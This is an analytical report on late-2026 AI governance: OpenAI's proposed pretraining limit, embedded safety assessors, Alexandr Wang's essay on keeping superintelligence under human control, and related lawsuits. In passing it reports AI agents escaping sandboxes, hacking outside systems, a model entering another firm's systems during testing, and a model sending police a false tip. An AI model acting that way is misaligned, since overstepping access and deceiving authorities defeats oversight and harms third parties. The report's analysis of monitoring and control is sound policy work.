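AI companies' most advanced models are often unreleased. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, describes three unreleased models on the loss curve that Anthropic published in December. The newest, from November, has a much lower pretraining loss than its predecessors and is significantly more capable than Anthropic's best public model. If inspectors tested only released products, they could miss a breach of the limit for months.

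Inspectors could look for hidden training runs by tracking computing power. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains that scaling up pretraining has required so much computing power and energy that regulators can see which companies are doing it. Training runs may be getting harder to detect, however. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, said that most Claude models released in 2026 each took fewer than 10²⁶ calculations to train, and many took far fewer, 机器之心 reports. A smaller run is easier to hide among the other work of a large data centre. *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (Perrigo, 2026) describes engineers who are developing technology to verify a slowdown.

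The alternative is to put people inside the companies. The embedded evaluators that Anthropic has promised would monitor measures such as how much AI research is done by AI and how the company divides its computing power, according to Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. OpenAI's pilot is too narrow for this, because METR will study one large training run and learn little about whether OpenAI is conducting another.

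Such inspectors would learn valuable secrets, and a slowdown makes leaks more dangerous. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who recently joined OpenAI's board, argues that companies should pause progress on algorithms until they can protect their model weights and research. Otherwise, he says, China could steal the technology, and American companies could no longer risk slowing down even if their models were going wrong. He was speaking as a private citizen to Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*. Companies would have to let inspectors see enough to reassure rivals without making theft easier.

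### What a limit would have to cover

A company could keep its promise on pretraining and still build much more capable models. Kaplan of Anthropic warned that a limit on pretraining alone would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. His figures, reported in The Rupture Brief, show how much difference reinforcement learning can make. GPT-4o and OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, have about the same pretraining loss but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's capability index. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that a later reasoning model, o3, reached 149 with roughly the same loss.

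Kaplan thinks more reinforcement learning may be the more dangerous path. The July hack supports his view, since OpenAI traced part of its agents' behaviour to this kind of training. A badly designed limit could encourage more of it.

Another problem is that companies could keep inventing better training methods during the stop. When they restarted after a year, for example, they could use a year's worth of improvements at once and jump far past the limit before anyone had studied the models in between. Zach Stein-Perlman makes this objection in a comment on Davidmanheim's post. He would prefer to cap computing power or delay the deployment of new models.

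*How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) proposes a cap on the computing power a company spends on making AI more capable, with room left for safety work. Because companies could relabel their projects to escape the cap, Westover and Sheffield would rather count some harmless research as capabilities work than miss research that speeds up AI. Such a cap deals with reinforcement learning and unpublished methods better than a perplexity limit does, but inspectors would have to judge the purpose of thousands of experiments.

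Pachocki's phrase "other measurements" leaves room for limits of this kind. Without them, the agreement would restrict only the part of training that perplexity measures.

### Competition law

Governments usually want rival companies to compete, so an agreement to hold back better products could be illegal. In the United States, the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. The Justice Department used it in 1969 to sue American carmakers for agreeing to delay pollution controls, and the companies settled. A good motive is not always a defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety.

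AI companies would have a better case than the carmakers because they would be delaying a possible danger rather than a remedy for one. A court might still ask whether the agreement deprived customers of better or cheaper products, and whether a less restrictive rule would have been enough.

Kaplan says companies could adopt Pachocki's idea "individually", each making its own commitment. Separate promises are legally safer because the Sherman Act targets agreements, although matching promises after private talks could still attract suspicion. They are also weaker, because a company that can withdraw its promise whenever it likes gives its rivals little of the assurance they need to stop.

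A law requiring the limit would largely avoid this conflict, because companies would be obeying the government instead of making a deal with one another. AI Futures' *How to pace the US frontier* argues that the US government could already require companies to slow down, and that it would need very little preparation to do so. Its simplest option is a temporary pause on improving the most advanced models, including those that companies use only internally. A pause required by the government is closer to the mandated standards Pachocki wanted in September than to the industry agreement he proposed in November.

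### Companies that do not join

Adding more companies makes trust harder. If A had four rivals instead of one, and each was 90% likely to keep its promise, the chance that all four would do so would be about 66%. That is just under the two-thirds confidence A needed to stop. The calculation assumes that the rivals decide independently and that a single rival breaking its promise does as much damage as B did in the table.

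Chinese developers are the hardest case for such an agreement. They make the best models with downloadable weights, and these are some months behind the leading American models. If they were six months behind and American companies stopped for a year, the Chinese companies could reach the limit halfway through that year and then take the lead. Nobody could recall weights that the companies had already released, and anyone with enough computing power could train those models further.

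The gap might close more slowly than that if followers depend partly on copying the leaders, since a stop would leave them less to copy. Chinese companies would also face the same dangers from models they could not control. But theft could close the gap very quickly, and American companies would find it hard to keep to a limit once a rival had passed it.

Pachocki has called for governments to make international coordination a top priority. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) surveys ways for the two countries to check on each other, assuming that a slowdown by one alone doesn't work. Companies could start with an American agreement while governments negotiated, but it would probably last only as long as its members felt safely ahead.

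### How other companies and researchers responded

Anthropic has given the most detailed reply from a competitor. Kaplan called Pachocki's post a valuable contribution and said he was eager to work on shared measures. He agrees with the aim of avoiding recursive self-improvement without human oversight, but Anthropic would rather compare several measures at once. Newsroom America reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, welcomed OpenAI's scores as one step towards a common measure.

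Before Anthropic published its scores, Mowshowitz had called on every company building frontier models, including Anthropic and Google, to publish theirs. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI would be important members of an agreement, but none had accepted a limit by 7 December.

Outside researchers praised the data more than the limit. Ajeya Cotra of METR said perplexity was a natural measure to track and build limits around. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, thanked the company for sharing more than Anthropic had at that point.

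Davidmanheim thinks companies should stop all training first and agree on the rules afterwards, because the danger is high and poorly understood. Stein-Perlman doubts that a stop at a limit could end safely. He says researchers have no way to get strong evidence that it is safe to resume, and are unlikely to find one soon. If he is right, companies would have to choose between stopping for a very long time and restarting after meeting a goal too weak to justify it. Lorica would track how much AI development is done by AI, and whether monitoring is improving, as closely as the usual measures of performance.

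### Whether the proposal favours companies already ahead

If the limit were set just beyond OpenAI's current models, OpenAI could finish its next generation, and then no one would be allowed to build anything better. The leading companies would keep their customers, computing power and experience with reinforcement learning. A large company could also afford strict requirements for monitoring and safety cases more easily than a new one could.

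OpenAI's choice of perplexity as the measure adds to the suspicion, because the company has tracked it since at least 2019. The measure could also treat competitors unfairly. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens, so a careless comparison would make them look closer to the limit than OpenAI's. OpenAI's employees replied that this was easy to correct, but he thinks a company acting in good faith should not leave its rivals to explain why a rule needs adjusting. Faisal cites MIT Technology Review's point that a company's warnings about the power of its own technology can also serve as marketing.

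On the other hand, a fixed limit stops the leader first. Suppose company A is at 0.76, company B is at 0.82 and the limit is 0.70. If both improve at the rate METR measured for OpenAI in 2026, A reaches the limit after about four and a half months and B after about nine. A would have to wait while B caught up, and a stop of five months or more would erase A's lead in pretraining. OpenAI also gave competitors useful information by publishing its scores, which would be unusual for a company trying to protect an advantage.

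For pretraining, the proposal looks more likely to help followers than leaders, provided the stop lasts long enough. The suspicion that it favors leaders is more reasonable if the limit ignores reinforcement learning, because the companies with the most computing power could use that kind of training to keep pulling ahead. It would also be reasonable if the leaders alone decided when the monitoring goal had been met, since they could declare success just as their rivals caught up.

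## Alexandr Wang's call to keep superintelligence under human control

On 22 November, the day Pachocki proposed shared limits, Alexandr Wang posted an essay on X called "Superintelligence is Arriving". Wang, then 29, is Meta's chief AI officer and leads Meta Superintelligence Labs, which develops the company's most advanced models. He joined in June 2025, when Meta invested $14.3 billion in Scale AI, the data company he co-founded. Lichtenberg (2026), in *'Superintelligence is arriving'*, cites a count of more than 8 million views in the post's first half day.

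Wang addresses a broader subject than Pachocki does. He argues that people should not accept a future in which AI makes society's decisions.

### Wang's argument

Wang starts with the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers that a mathematician at Anthropic had just proved with the company's model, Claude. Wang reasons that if AI can solve a problem that hard, the hardest part of building superintelligence is probably done. He describes the remaining obstacles as "domain-specific know-how, plumbing, and experimentation".

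Wang expects models to take over all of AI research and become "clearly superhuman" at improving themselves, according to The Express Tribune's *Meta AI chief says superintelligence is coming* (2026). They could then advance work in biology, weapons and economics faster than people could follow. He finds it hard to imagine humanity controlling "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement", or systems a thousand times more capable than people in every field.

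He then tells his own industry that it is "lazy thinking" to treat superintelligence as inevitable and safety as the only problem left. He writes that companies should leave their "default path" and build technology that gives everyone more agency. He rejects a "handover" of society to AI.

### What the Riemann proof shows about general ability

The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which for s greater than 1 is the endless sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … Mathematicians extend the function to complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part, and ask where it equals zero. Some of these zeros are easy to find. Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that all the others have a real part of ½.

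If so, the number of primes below a given number stays close to what a standard formula predicts. For example, there are 78,498 primes below one million, and the formula predicts about 78,628, an error of 130. The hypothesis implies that this error is below about 550, and it implies a similar limit for every larger number.

Levent Alpöge, the mathematician at Anthropic, announced the proof on 20 November. Giella (2026), in *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans*, quotes him recalling that he guided Claude through the work until it "began to leave me in awe". The proof was therefore a collaboration, but Claude can't have copied it from its training data, because no earlier proof existed. Wang has good grounds for saying that intelligence is no longer the main obstacle, at least in mathematics.

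Mathematics suits AI unusually well, however, because a proof is much easier to check than to find. Suppose a model solves a problem in only 1 of every 1,000 attempts. If a computer can check each attempt, 5,000 attempts give a 99% chance of finding at least one correct proof. Without those checks, someone would have 5,000 answers, about five of them right, and wouldn't know which. A government can't try an economic policy 5,000 times and keep the best result.

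Besides the proof, Wang points to two years of progress in coding, cybersecurity and AI agents, according to The New Indian Express' *Meta AI chief Alexander Wang warns humanity must rethink control* (2026). This progress is better evidence of general ability than the proof because it is closer to ordinary work, but it comes from fields with quick feedback, since a program runs or fails. Even in coding, the best agents left most of the SWE-CoWork tasks unfinished.

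The obstacles Wang lists could also take a long time to remove. He writes that building an atomic bomb was a "homework problem" compared with the Riemann hypothesis. Yet the Manhattan Project, which built the first bombs, employed more than 100,000 people and spent most of its budget on factories for making uranium and plutonium, which in Wang's terms were plumbing. Even if he is right that the hardest intellectual step is over, superintelligence may arrive later than he expects.

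### Whether AI will take over AI research

AI's skills in mathematics are more likely to carry over to AI research than to most fields, because researchers can measure whether a new training method works. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel made this case in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), published nine days before Wang's essay. He expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

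In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, Lambert (2026) agrees that AI will soon be superhuman at the engineering behind large training runs. He expects this to make experiments much easier, but not to produce models that are "dramatically different in nature". In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) is also sceptical of recursive self-improvement.

The disagreement is largely about the parts of research that AI doesn't speed up. Suppose engineering takes 70% of a research project's time, and having ideas and waiting for results take the other 30%. If AI makes the engineering ten times faster and changes nothing else, the whole project is only 2.7 times faster. Even instant engineering would make it only 3.3 times faster. To produce the runaway progress Wang fears, AI would also have to supply better ideas or find ways to learn more from fewer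 experiments.

Wang could be right about control even if Patel's dates are wrong. Even a threefold speedup in research would strain the people supervising it, and METR's estimate for Anthropic suggests that some kinds of progress have already doubled in speed.

### Whether people could stay in control

Wang's claim is close to true by definition because it concerns a "fully unconstrained" process, and a process without constraints is one that nobody controls. The harder question is whether companies could let AI improve itself within limits and still understand what it was doing.

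The figure of 1,000 is also hard to interpret, because intelligence has no agreed unit. But a large gap in speed or numbers would cause problems by itself. If AI researchers finished 400 experiments a day and a person needed two hours to understand each one, a company would need 100 full-time reviewers. If AI made the research ten times faster, it would need 1,000 reviewers. A company could use other AI systems as reviewers, but then people would be in control only if those systems were trustworthy. Kanchwala (2026) reports in *'Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI'* that Wang makes a similar point about research moving too fast for humans to understand or monitor.

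The hack of Hugging Face supports Wang on this point. OpenAI's agents were nowhere near a thousand times smarter than its staff, yet for several days no employee knew what the agents were doing.

But people can sometimes oversee work they could not have done themselves. A mathematician who could never have proved the Riemann hypothesis may be able to follow a proof of it, and a computer can check each step. Control is therefore most realistic where the work is easy to check. A superintelligent system's advice on a war or an economy would be much harder to check, because a mistake might not show for years.

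### Leaving the default path

Piper (2026) writes in *Losing control of AI is actually the plan* that OpenAI and Anthropic intend to hand as much of their research as possible to AI. On this default path, she writes, people could eventually do little more than read the results and review the reports. Progress would speed up, but human oversight would shrink.

Wang is right that companies chose this plan and could choose another. Believing that superintelligence is inevitable can help bring it about, but rejecting that belief doesn't remove the competition that makes a shared limit hard to agree on.

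Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #197*, also opposes a handover, but thinks saying so is not a plan. He expects very strong pressure to hand over control once superintelligence exists, and says every known alternative looks even worse in some way. He argues that if nobody can work out what to do even with a superintelligence that shares human aims, it makes little sense to keep trying to build one.

A controlled approach would need at least some of the following:

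- A limit on how much AI research a company lets AI do without a person's approval, and a way to measure it.
- A rule that people must understand a change to the training method before the company uses it on the next model.
- Monitoring of internal models as well as released ones, with somebody who has the authority to stop a run.
- Outside inspectors who can confirm all this.

Coverage of the essay reports no proposal from Wang on any of these. Faisal (2026), in *Meta's AI Chief Says Superintelligence Is Arriving*, notes that Wang wants companies to treat safety work as urgently as work on capabilities but does not call for a halt. That leaves open what Meta would do if its rivals stayed on the default path, or if its own models began to improve faster than its staff could follow.

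The most specific idea comes from Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. Wang said in a follow-up post that Zuckerberg had called on all AI companies, including Meta, to devote the "vast majority" of their computing power to serving people and customers instead of recursive self-improvement. This would slow the process Wang worries about, but limiting research to a share of computing power is a weak constraint when the total is growing. If a company with a million AI chips kept 80% for customers, it would have 200,000 left for research. If it then doubled its chips, it could use 400,000 for research and still keep its promise. Companies would also have to agree on what counts as self-improvement, since almost any research on models could contribute to it.

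### Meta's own record

Zuckerberg's plans are hard to reconcile with Wang's essay. In an August essay that Giella describes, Zuckerberg wrote that the best path was "delivering superintelligence to everyone", and that he was surprised by how much AI developers talked of doom. Both men say they want AI to give individuals more power. Spreading superintelligence widely would prevent a few people from controlling it, but if Wang is right that nobody can control a system far more capable than humans, giving one to everyone would not keep it under human control.

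Meta's spending also suggests it expects to keep competing. According to Lichtenberg, Meta has raised the low end of its 2026 capital spending forecast in every quarterly report this year, from $115 billion in January to $135 billion in October. Much of this spending is on AI infrastructure. Faisal reports that Zuckerberg had earlier rejected calls from Dario Amodei and Sam Altman for a coordinated slowdown. The idea was already dividing the industry in September, according to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026).

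Meta's written safety policy, the *Frontier AI Framework*, covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons when it was published in February 2025. Under that policy, Meta would not release a model that reached its "high" level of risk, and it would stop developing one that reached "critical" until it could reduce the danger. That version set no limit on AI that improves itself. By April 2026, when it launched its Muse Spark model, Meta was also testing for loss of control. Such tests are relevant to Wang's concern, but a model can pass them and still help build a successor that would fail them.

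In August 2026, Meta confirmed that one of its models had entered another company's systems during a test, CNN reported. Meta had therefore already faced a small version of the problem Wang describes, with a model well short of superintelligence.

After his essay was criticized, Wang defended Meta's record. He said the company was investing more in safety every day, had "rigorous processes" to make every step safe, and had delayed the launch of its Muse models by months over safety concerns. The delay was a real sacrifice and is the best evidence that Meta sometimes acts on such concerns. But delaying a launch protects only people who would have used the product, and does nothing about a model that escapes during internal testing, as happened at both Meta and OpenAI.

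All of these measures came before the essay. Neither Lichtenberg nor Giella reports any new commitment from Meta, such as a limit on training, a change to its safety policy or a promise to admit outside evaluators.

### Lawmakers who want a ban

Within hours, Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat from Arizona, shared the essay and called on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. Senator Cory Booker urged Congress the same day to rein in the race to recursive self-improvement. Jon Favreau, President Obama's former chief speechwriter, wanted elected officials to stop AI companies from handing control to machines, and the conservative commentator Megyn Kelly asked how many more warnings it would take to get a serious response.

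Ansari co-sponsors the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September. Faisal reports that the bill would freeze the training, fine-tuning and release of models built with at least 10²⁵ calculations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had staff and safety rules. It would also ban superintelligence permanently and punish reckless violations with up to 20 years in prison. The bill was still in committee in both chambers in late November, and President Trump has favoured American dominance in AI over a slowdown.

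Wang told Favreau that the path to superintelligence was not inevitable. He didn't endorse a ban, but his premises make one hard to dismiss. If humanity could not control a system a thousand times more capable than people, the simplest way to stay in control would be not to build it. To reject a ban, Wang would have to argue that companies can stop at a safer level of ability, or that a ban would fail because other countries would ignore it. Either argument would need more detail about limits and enforcement than he has given.

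Congress also has a milder option, the AI Kill Switch Act from Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, which would require developers to keep a way to suspend or shut down their systems in an emergency. That would help people stay in charge of current models if they noticed the emergency in time.

### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

Three days after Wang's essay, Axios presented it as part of a wider split. Mills (2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, citing people familiar with the company's internal discussions, that some Anthropic employees had come to believe humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems once it is safe. Supporters of this view compare it to self-driving cars, saying that once AI is clearly safer, insisting on a human driver leads to more deaths.

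Mills contrasted this with Wang's rejection of a handover and Altman's remark earlier in November: "I want people to have the agency over the future." Neither man named Anthropic. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told her that expecting a handover was extremely common among people who work on AI safety, though not all of them welcome it.

She also collected past statements by Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In February he said society would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI. He had earlier imagined AI systems leading scientific research and giving orders to humans. He had also described a possible future economy in which AI distributes resources by its own judgement, perhaps derived from human values. But he had said people would want to stay in charge in many cases, even where they made worse decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios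 that Amodei had often argued for human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine it.

Amodei replied on X the same day. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) quotes him as calling it "absurd" to suggest that he wants people to surrender their free will. He said AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) reports that he opposes letting AI govern but thinks it is often desirable to let it complete a task such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Castro notes that Axios stood by its report.

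Amodei's distinction fits most of his earlier remarks. Letting AI drive a car or run a laboratory doesn't mean letting it rule, and "surrendering free will" describes neither well. The passage about the economy is harder to square with the distinction, because deciding who gets what is a large part of governing. He had described it only as a possibility, but The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) notes that his reply did not address those earlier remarks. Some employees' views are also separate from his own, so his denial doesn't show that Axios was wrong about them.

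Wang also accused other AI executives of repeating slogans about human control without making different products or taking the hard questions seriously. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads AI at Microsoft, agreed with him (Constantin, 2026, *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*). The charge partly applies to Wang himself, who announced nothing new, although Muse had been delayed. Both sides also had commercial interests. Anthropic had gone public the week before, and its shares fell below their offering price on the day Amodei posted.

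Amodei and Wang disagree less about recursive self-improvement than their quarrel suggests, since Amodei also said it might need limits. Recursive self-improvement is also where tasks are hardest to distinguish from decisions. Writing code for the next model is a task, and Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September. But if AI also chose which experiments to run and judged the results, people could approve every new model without understanding it.

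## Whether the lawsuit prompted the moves

California's lawsuit probably did not prompt any of the three moves. OpenAI had agreed terms with at least one assessor before the state filed, Pachocki had wanted AI companies to slow down together since September, and Wang was responding to a mathematical proof. The state's investigation of OpenAI is a more plausible cause, because it became public at about the time that Altman promised to let outside evaluators in.

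| Move | First promised or proposed | Settled or published | Reason given | Mention of the lawsuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's outside assessors | 12 September, by Altman | Transluce's terms by 13 November; all four named on 16 November | Commitments under the White House Accord | None by Transluce; none reported from OpenAI |
| Pachocki's shared limit | 6 September, in "An Alien Mind" | 22 November | AI may soon improve training faster than it improves monitoring | None reported |
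| Wang's essay | No earlier version reported | 22 November | The proof of the Riemann hypothesis and other recent progress in AI | None reported |

The last column is the weakest evidence in the table, and the dates are more useful. A company rarely says that a lawsuit changed its behaviour, because that could sound like an admission.

### When OpenAI agreed to admit the assessors

Transluce dated the announcement of its agreement with OpenAI Friday 13 November, and California sued on Monday 16 November. In the announcement, Transluce described the agreement as already made and gave its length, its start in early December and the rules for publishing. Mowshowitz writes that OpenAI signed agreements with all four organisations on the 16th. That doesn't fit Transluce's announcement, but it may be true of some of the other organisations.

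Preparations had begun before the lawsuit. Apollo Research wrote on 29 September that it had been taking steps towards becoming an embedded evaluator for a couple of months, so it started at about the time of the July hack. OpenAI's description of METR's second assessment, which would test its monitors, links to a METR proposal from 14 October.

Bonta's investigation could have influenced these moves. States had begun pressing OpenAI about the hack by August, so the company had reason to expect legal trouble when Altman made his pledge.

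But OpenAI had already let METR and Redwood Research work on its premises in August, before the formal investigation became public. The pledge also had a more immediate cause, an essay that Dario Amodei of Anthropic published on 12 September urging the industry to slow down together. Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day, according to ABC News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Altman's promise of employee-level access matched one that Anthropic had just made, and Bonta's investigation of OpenAI doesn't explain why Anthropic went first.

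Mowshowitz thinks "no one was forcing OpenAI to do anything" when it brought in the assessors. No court or agency had ordered it to, but companies often act voluntarily to avoid being forced to later.

The programme at most partly addresses the state's complaints. The assessors may test OpenAI's monitoring, which Bonta considers inadequate, but none of them is clearly responsible for its sandboxes. The programme also does not require OpenAI to publish the incident details that he says it withheld. Releasing those details would have been an obvious first step if OpenAI had designed the programme to satisfy Bonta.

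Legal pressure could even have made the programme narrower. A state investigating a company might later demand to see anything an outside assessor writes down, so OpenAI's lawyers would have had a reason to limit what assessors could read and which employees they could talk to. There is no direct evidence that this happened. OpenAI set out its main limits on publication on 22 September, eight days before Bonta served his subpoena, though the investigation was already public by then.

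### Whether OpenAI timed the announcement

Even if the agreements were ready, OpenAI could have learned that a lawsuit was coming and timed the announcement to coincide with it. Boone quotes the company as saying it had "engaged" with Bonta's office, and attorneys general often talk to a company before suing it. A safety announcement on the same day would give reporters something favourable for their stories.

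The timing fits this theory but doesn't prove it. Apollo started its thread about the pilot at 8 a.m. Pacific time on 16 November, according to the time encoded in the post's ID number. Because it went out on the hour, the thread was probably scheduled rather than written in a hurry to respond to that morning's news. The California Attorney General created the web page announcing the suit on the morning of 15 November and last changed it at 10:47 a.m. on the 16th. Apollo's news may well have come out first, though the page could have been public before that last change.

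The shared date looks less surprising given Transluce's date. Someone might start with a 10% chance that OpenAI would time its announcement to the suit, and a 50% chance that it would then pick the same day. If the announcement was otherwise equally likely to fall on any of 20 working days, the coincidence would raise the 10% to 53%. But Transluce was ready on a Friday, and California sued on the next working day. If there was a one-in-three chance of an announcement that Monday even without the suit, the coincidence would raise the 10% only to 14%. All these starting figures are guesses, but the result depends heavily on whether OpenAI was about to announce the programme anyway.

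The unfinished state of the programme is better evidence for the theory. OpenAI and METR had agreed only preliminarily on the second assessment, and OpenAI was still arguing with Apollo about access in December. A company in a hurry might announce arrangements like these before they were ready, but so might one that regarded the programme as a pilot and expected to work out the details later.

OpenAI's reply to the lawsuit, however, suggests that the company did not time its announcement of four assessors to soften the news of the suit. Its spokesperson listed steps OpenAI had taken since the hack, but the list, as Boone and other reporters relayed it, did not mention the assessors, whom OpenAI had named that day. The reply would have been the easiest place to mention them.

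Internal records could settle the question. The most useful would be messages showing when OpenAI learned of the filing date, and earlier drafts of the announcement with a different date. The case that OpenAI timed the announcement around the lawsuit would be strong if it had planned to announce the programme on 1 December and moved the date forward after a call from Bonta's office, but weak if it had planned on 16 November since October. The state may be able to obtain the records during the lawsuit, and the assessors could also say whether OpenAI asked them to hurry.

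### Pachocki's proposal and Wang's essay

Both men published six days after the filing, so they had time to react to it. But Pachocki's position dated from September, and the scores he published in November only made it more specific.

His proposal also does little to address California's allegations. Bonta is suing over how OpenAI tested models it already had, and a limit on the next generation would not have stopped the agents from leaving their sandbox in July.

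OpenAI had a legal reason to keep quiet about shared limits. On 18 September, six days after the chief executives endorsed a slowdown, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceXAI in federal court in California. They argue that the companies broke antitrust law by agreeing to develop AI more slowly than they would have if they were competing, and that subscribers will get less for their money. They want to represent paying subscribers nationwide. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, also objects to leaving AI safety to "private self-serving agreements" between powerful companies.

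Amodei had foreseen the problem and suggested in his essay that the US government issue a narrow waiver for some safety conversations between companies. Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption or new legislation before starting. When Pachocki proposed common limits two months later, he was extending an idea that had already led to a lawsuit against his employer, so fear of being sued is a poor explanation for his proposal.

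Wang's essay has even less connection to California's case, because Meta is not a defendant. The proof Wang wrote about had come out only two days earlier, which explains the timing more simply than the lawsuit does. Meta could reasonably have worried about being sued next, since Bonta was also watching the rest of the industry and one of Meta's models had entered another company's systems. But publishing doubts that people could control vastly superhuman AI would be an odd way to reduce that risk.

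Bonta's newsletter about the lawsuit also came out on 22 November. The News International notes that the newsletter is weekly, so he would probably have published something that day whatever the AI companies did.

### The nonprofit groups' suit

Wang's employer was a defendant in a different lawsuit. On 12 November, four days before California sued OpenAI, four nonprofit groups asked the San Francisco Superior Court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from developing or deploying new AI models. ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) describes the plaintiffs, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, the Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI, as online safety and consumer advocacy groups. Their lawyers include Matthew Platkin, a former Attorney General of New Jersey.

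The groups want the court to bar the companies from building or releasing more capable systems. They also want it to bar AI systems from independently conducting or directing research into such systems, according to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026). The second request targets recursive self-improvement. Ten days later, Wang and Pachocki both wrote about this process.

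The groups rely on the Unfair Competition Law, one of the two laws in California's case. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the groups call five practices unlawful, including recursive self-improvement and the development of superintelligence. They allege that the companies endanger public health and interfere with people's use of their property, such as computer systems. These allegations are close to California's definition of a nuisance, so the two cases overlap there too.

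Much of the evidence comes from the companies' own leaders. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) quotes Altman, Amodei, Musk and Zuckerberg on the dangers of AI. It also quotes a 10 November investor filing in which Anthropic warned that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. The plaintiff groups argue that "Defendants are not wrong" about the dangers but have no realistic plan to prevent them.

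They also describe harm that AI agents have already caused or attempted. An Anthropic model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder, and OpenAI's agents tried to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library. These incidents make the case less dependent on predictions, but they are far less serious than the catastrophe the groups want the court to prevent. A judge could accept that the incidents happened and still think an order to improve testing would be enough.

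The four groups also have to show that they lost money or property, because a private plaintiff can't otherwise sue under the Unfair Competition Law. They say they had to divert resources from other planned work to deal with the threats from AI. In 2023 the California Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from the California Medical Association, which had spent staff time responding to an insurer's policy. Bonta doesn't have to show such a loss, because the law lets the Attorney General sue on behalf of the public.

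By 13 November no defendant had responded in court and no judge had ruled. The groups' suit came too late to explain the arrangement with the assessors, since OpenAI and Transluce could hardly have negotiated their terms overnight. The essays by Pachocki and Wang came after the suit, and their subject is closer to it than to California's case. But the suit gave both men a reason to say less, because the groups had just based a lawsuit on executives' warnings.

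### Pressure from researchers and governments

The two essays are closer in subject to METR's 5 November report on the pace of AI research at Anthropic than to either lawsuit. The report drew attention to AI speeding up AI research, which Pachocki wants to limit and Wang thinks people may be unable to control. The Riemann proof followed 15 days later. Neither the report nor the proof would have given OpenAI a new reason to hire assessors it had been preparing for since September.

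The assessors consider pressure from governments a more likely influence, and California was only one of several governments involved. Duball reported on 2 October, in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*, that the Federal Trade Commission, the main US consumer protection agency, was likely to escalate an inquiry into OpenAI and other developers. At that time, companies were also starting to adopt a self-regulatory safety framework from President Trump. This appears to be the White House Accord, which OpenAI gives as its reason for the programme.

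By mid-October, the European Commission had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €30 billion could be fined up to €900 million, far more than California's civil penalty, which would be $400,000 on a narrow count of violations.

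Congress also became more of a threat to the companies in November, when Democrats won back control. Many of them had stressed the need to regulate AI during the campaign. *The strongest AI bills yet*, published in December by the newsletter Transformer, compares three proposals, none of which is law: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a draft called the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The SAFE AI Act would also place government evaluators inside AI companies. A company that already has evaluators of its own choosing in its offices could argue that it does not need the government's.

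OpenAI was under so many pressures to act that no single one may have been necessary. If Bonta had never investigated the company, it would still have faced questions from Brussels and Washington, a rival's pledge and the embarrassment of the hack. It would probably have brought in some outside assessors anyway. His investigation may have affected how soon they arrived or how much they could see, but their published terms don't show which.

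### The cryptography statement of 5 December

A later announcement by OpenAI and Anthropic has a much clearer link to outside pressure. In early December The New York Times reported that the US National Security Agency had asked both companies to pause their research on cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secure. The agency reportedly also wanted any further work limited to a small team that would coordinate with it. The companies had told the government about weaknesses in cryptography that their AI models had found.

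On 5 December the two companies said in a joint statement that they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks. The statement concerned the same research as the reported request, and the news of one came within days of the other. The restriction on access also resembles part of what the agency reportedly wanted. None of the November moves matches California's demands that closely.

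Even here, the agency may not have caused everything the companies did. They had reported the weaknesses themselves, so they might have restricted access without being asked. They also did not announce the pause that the agency reportedly asked for.

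## What the moves could change in court

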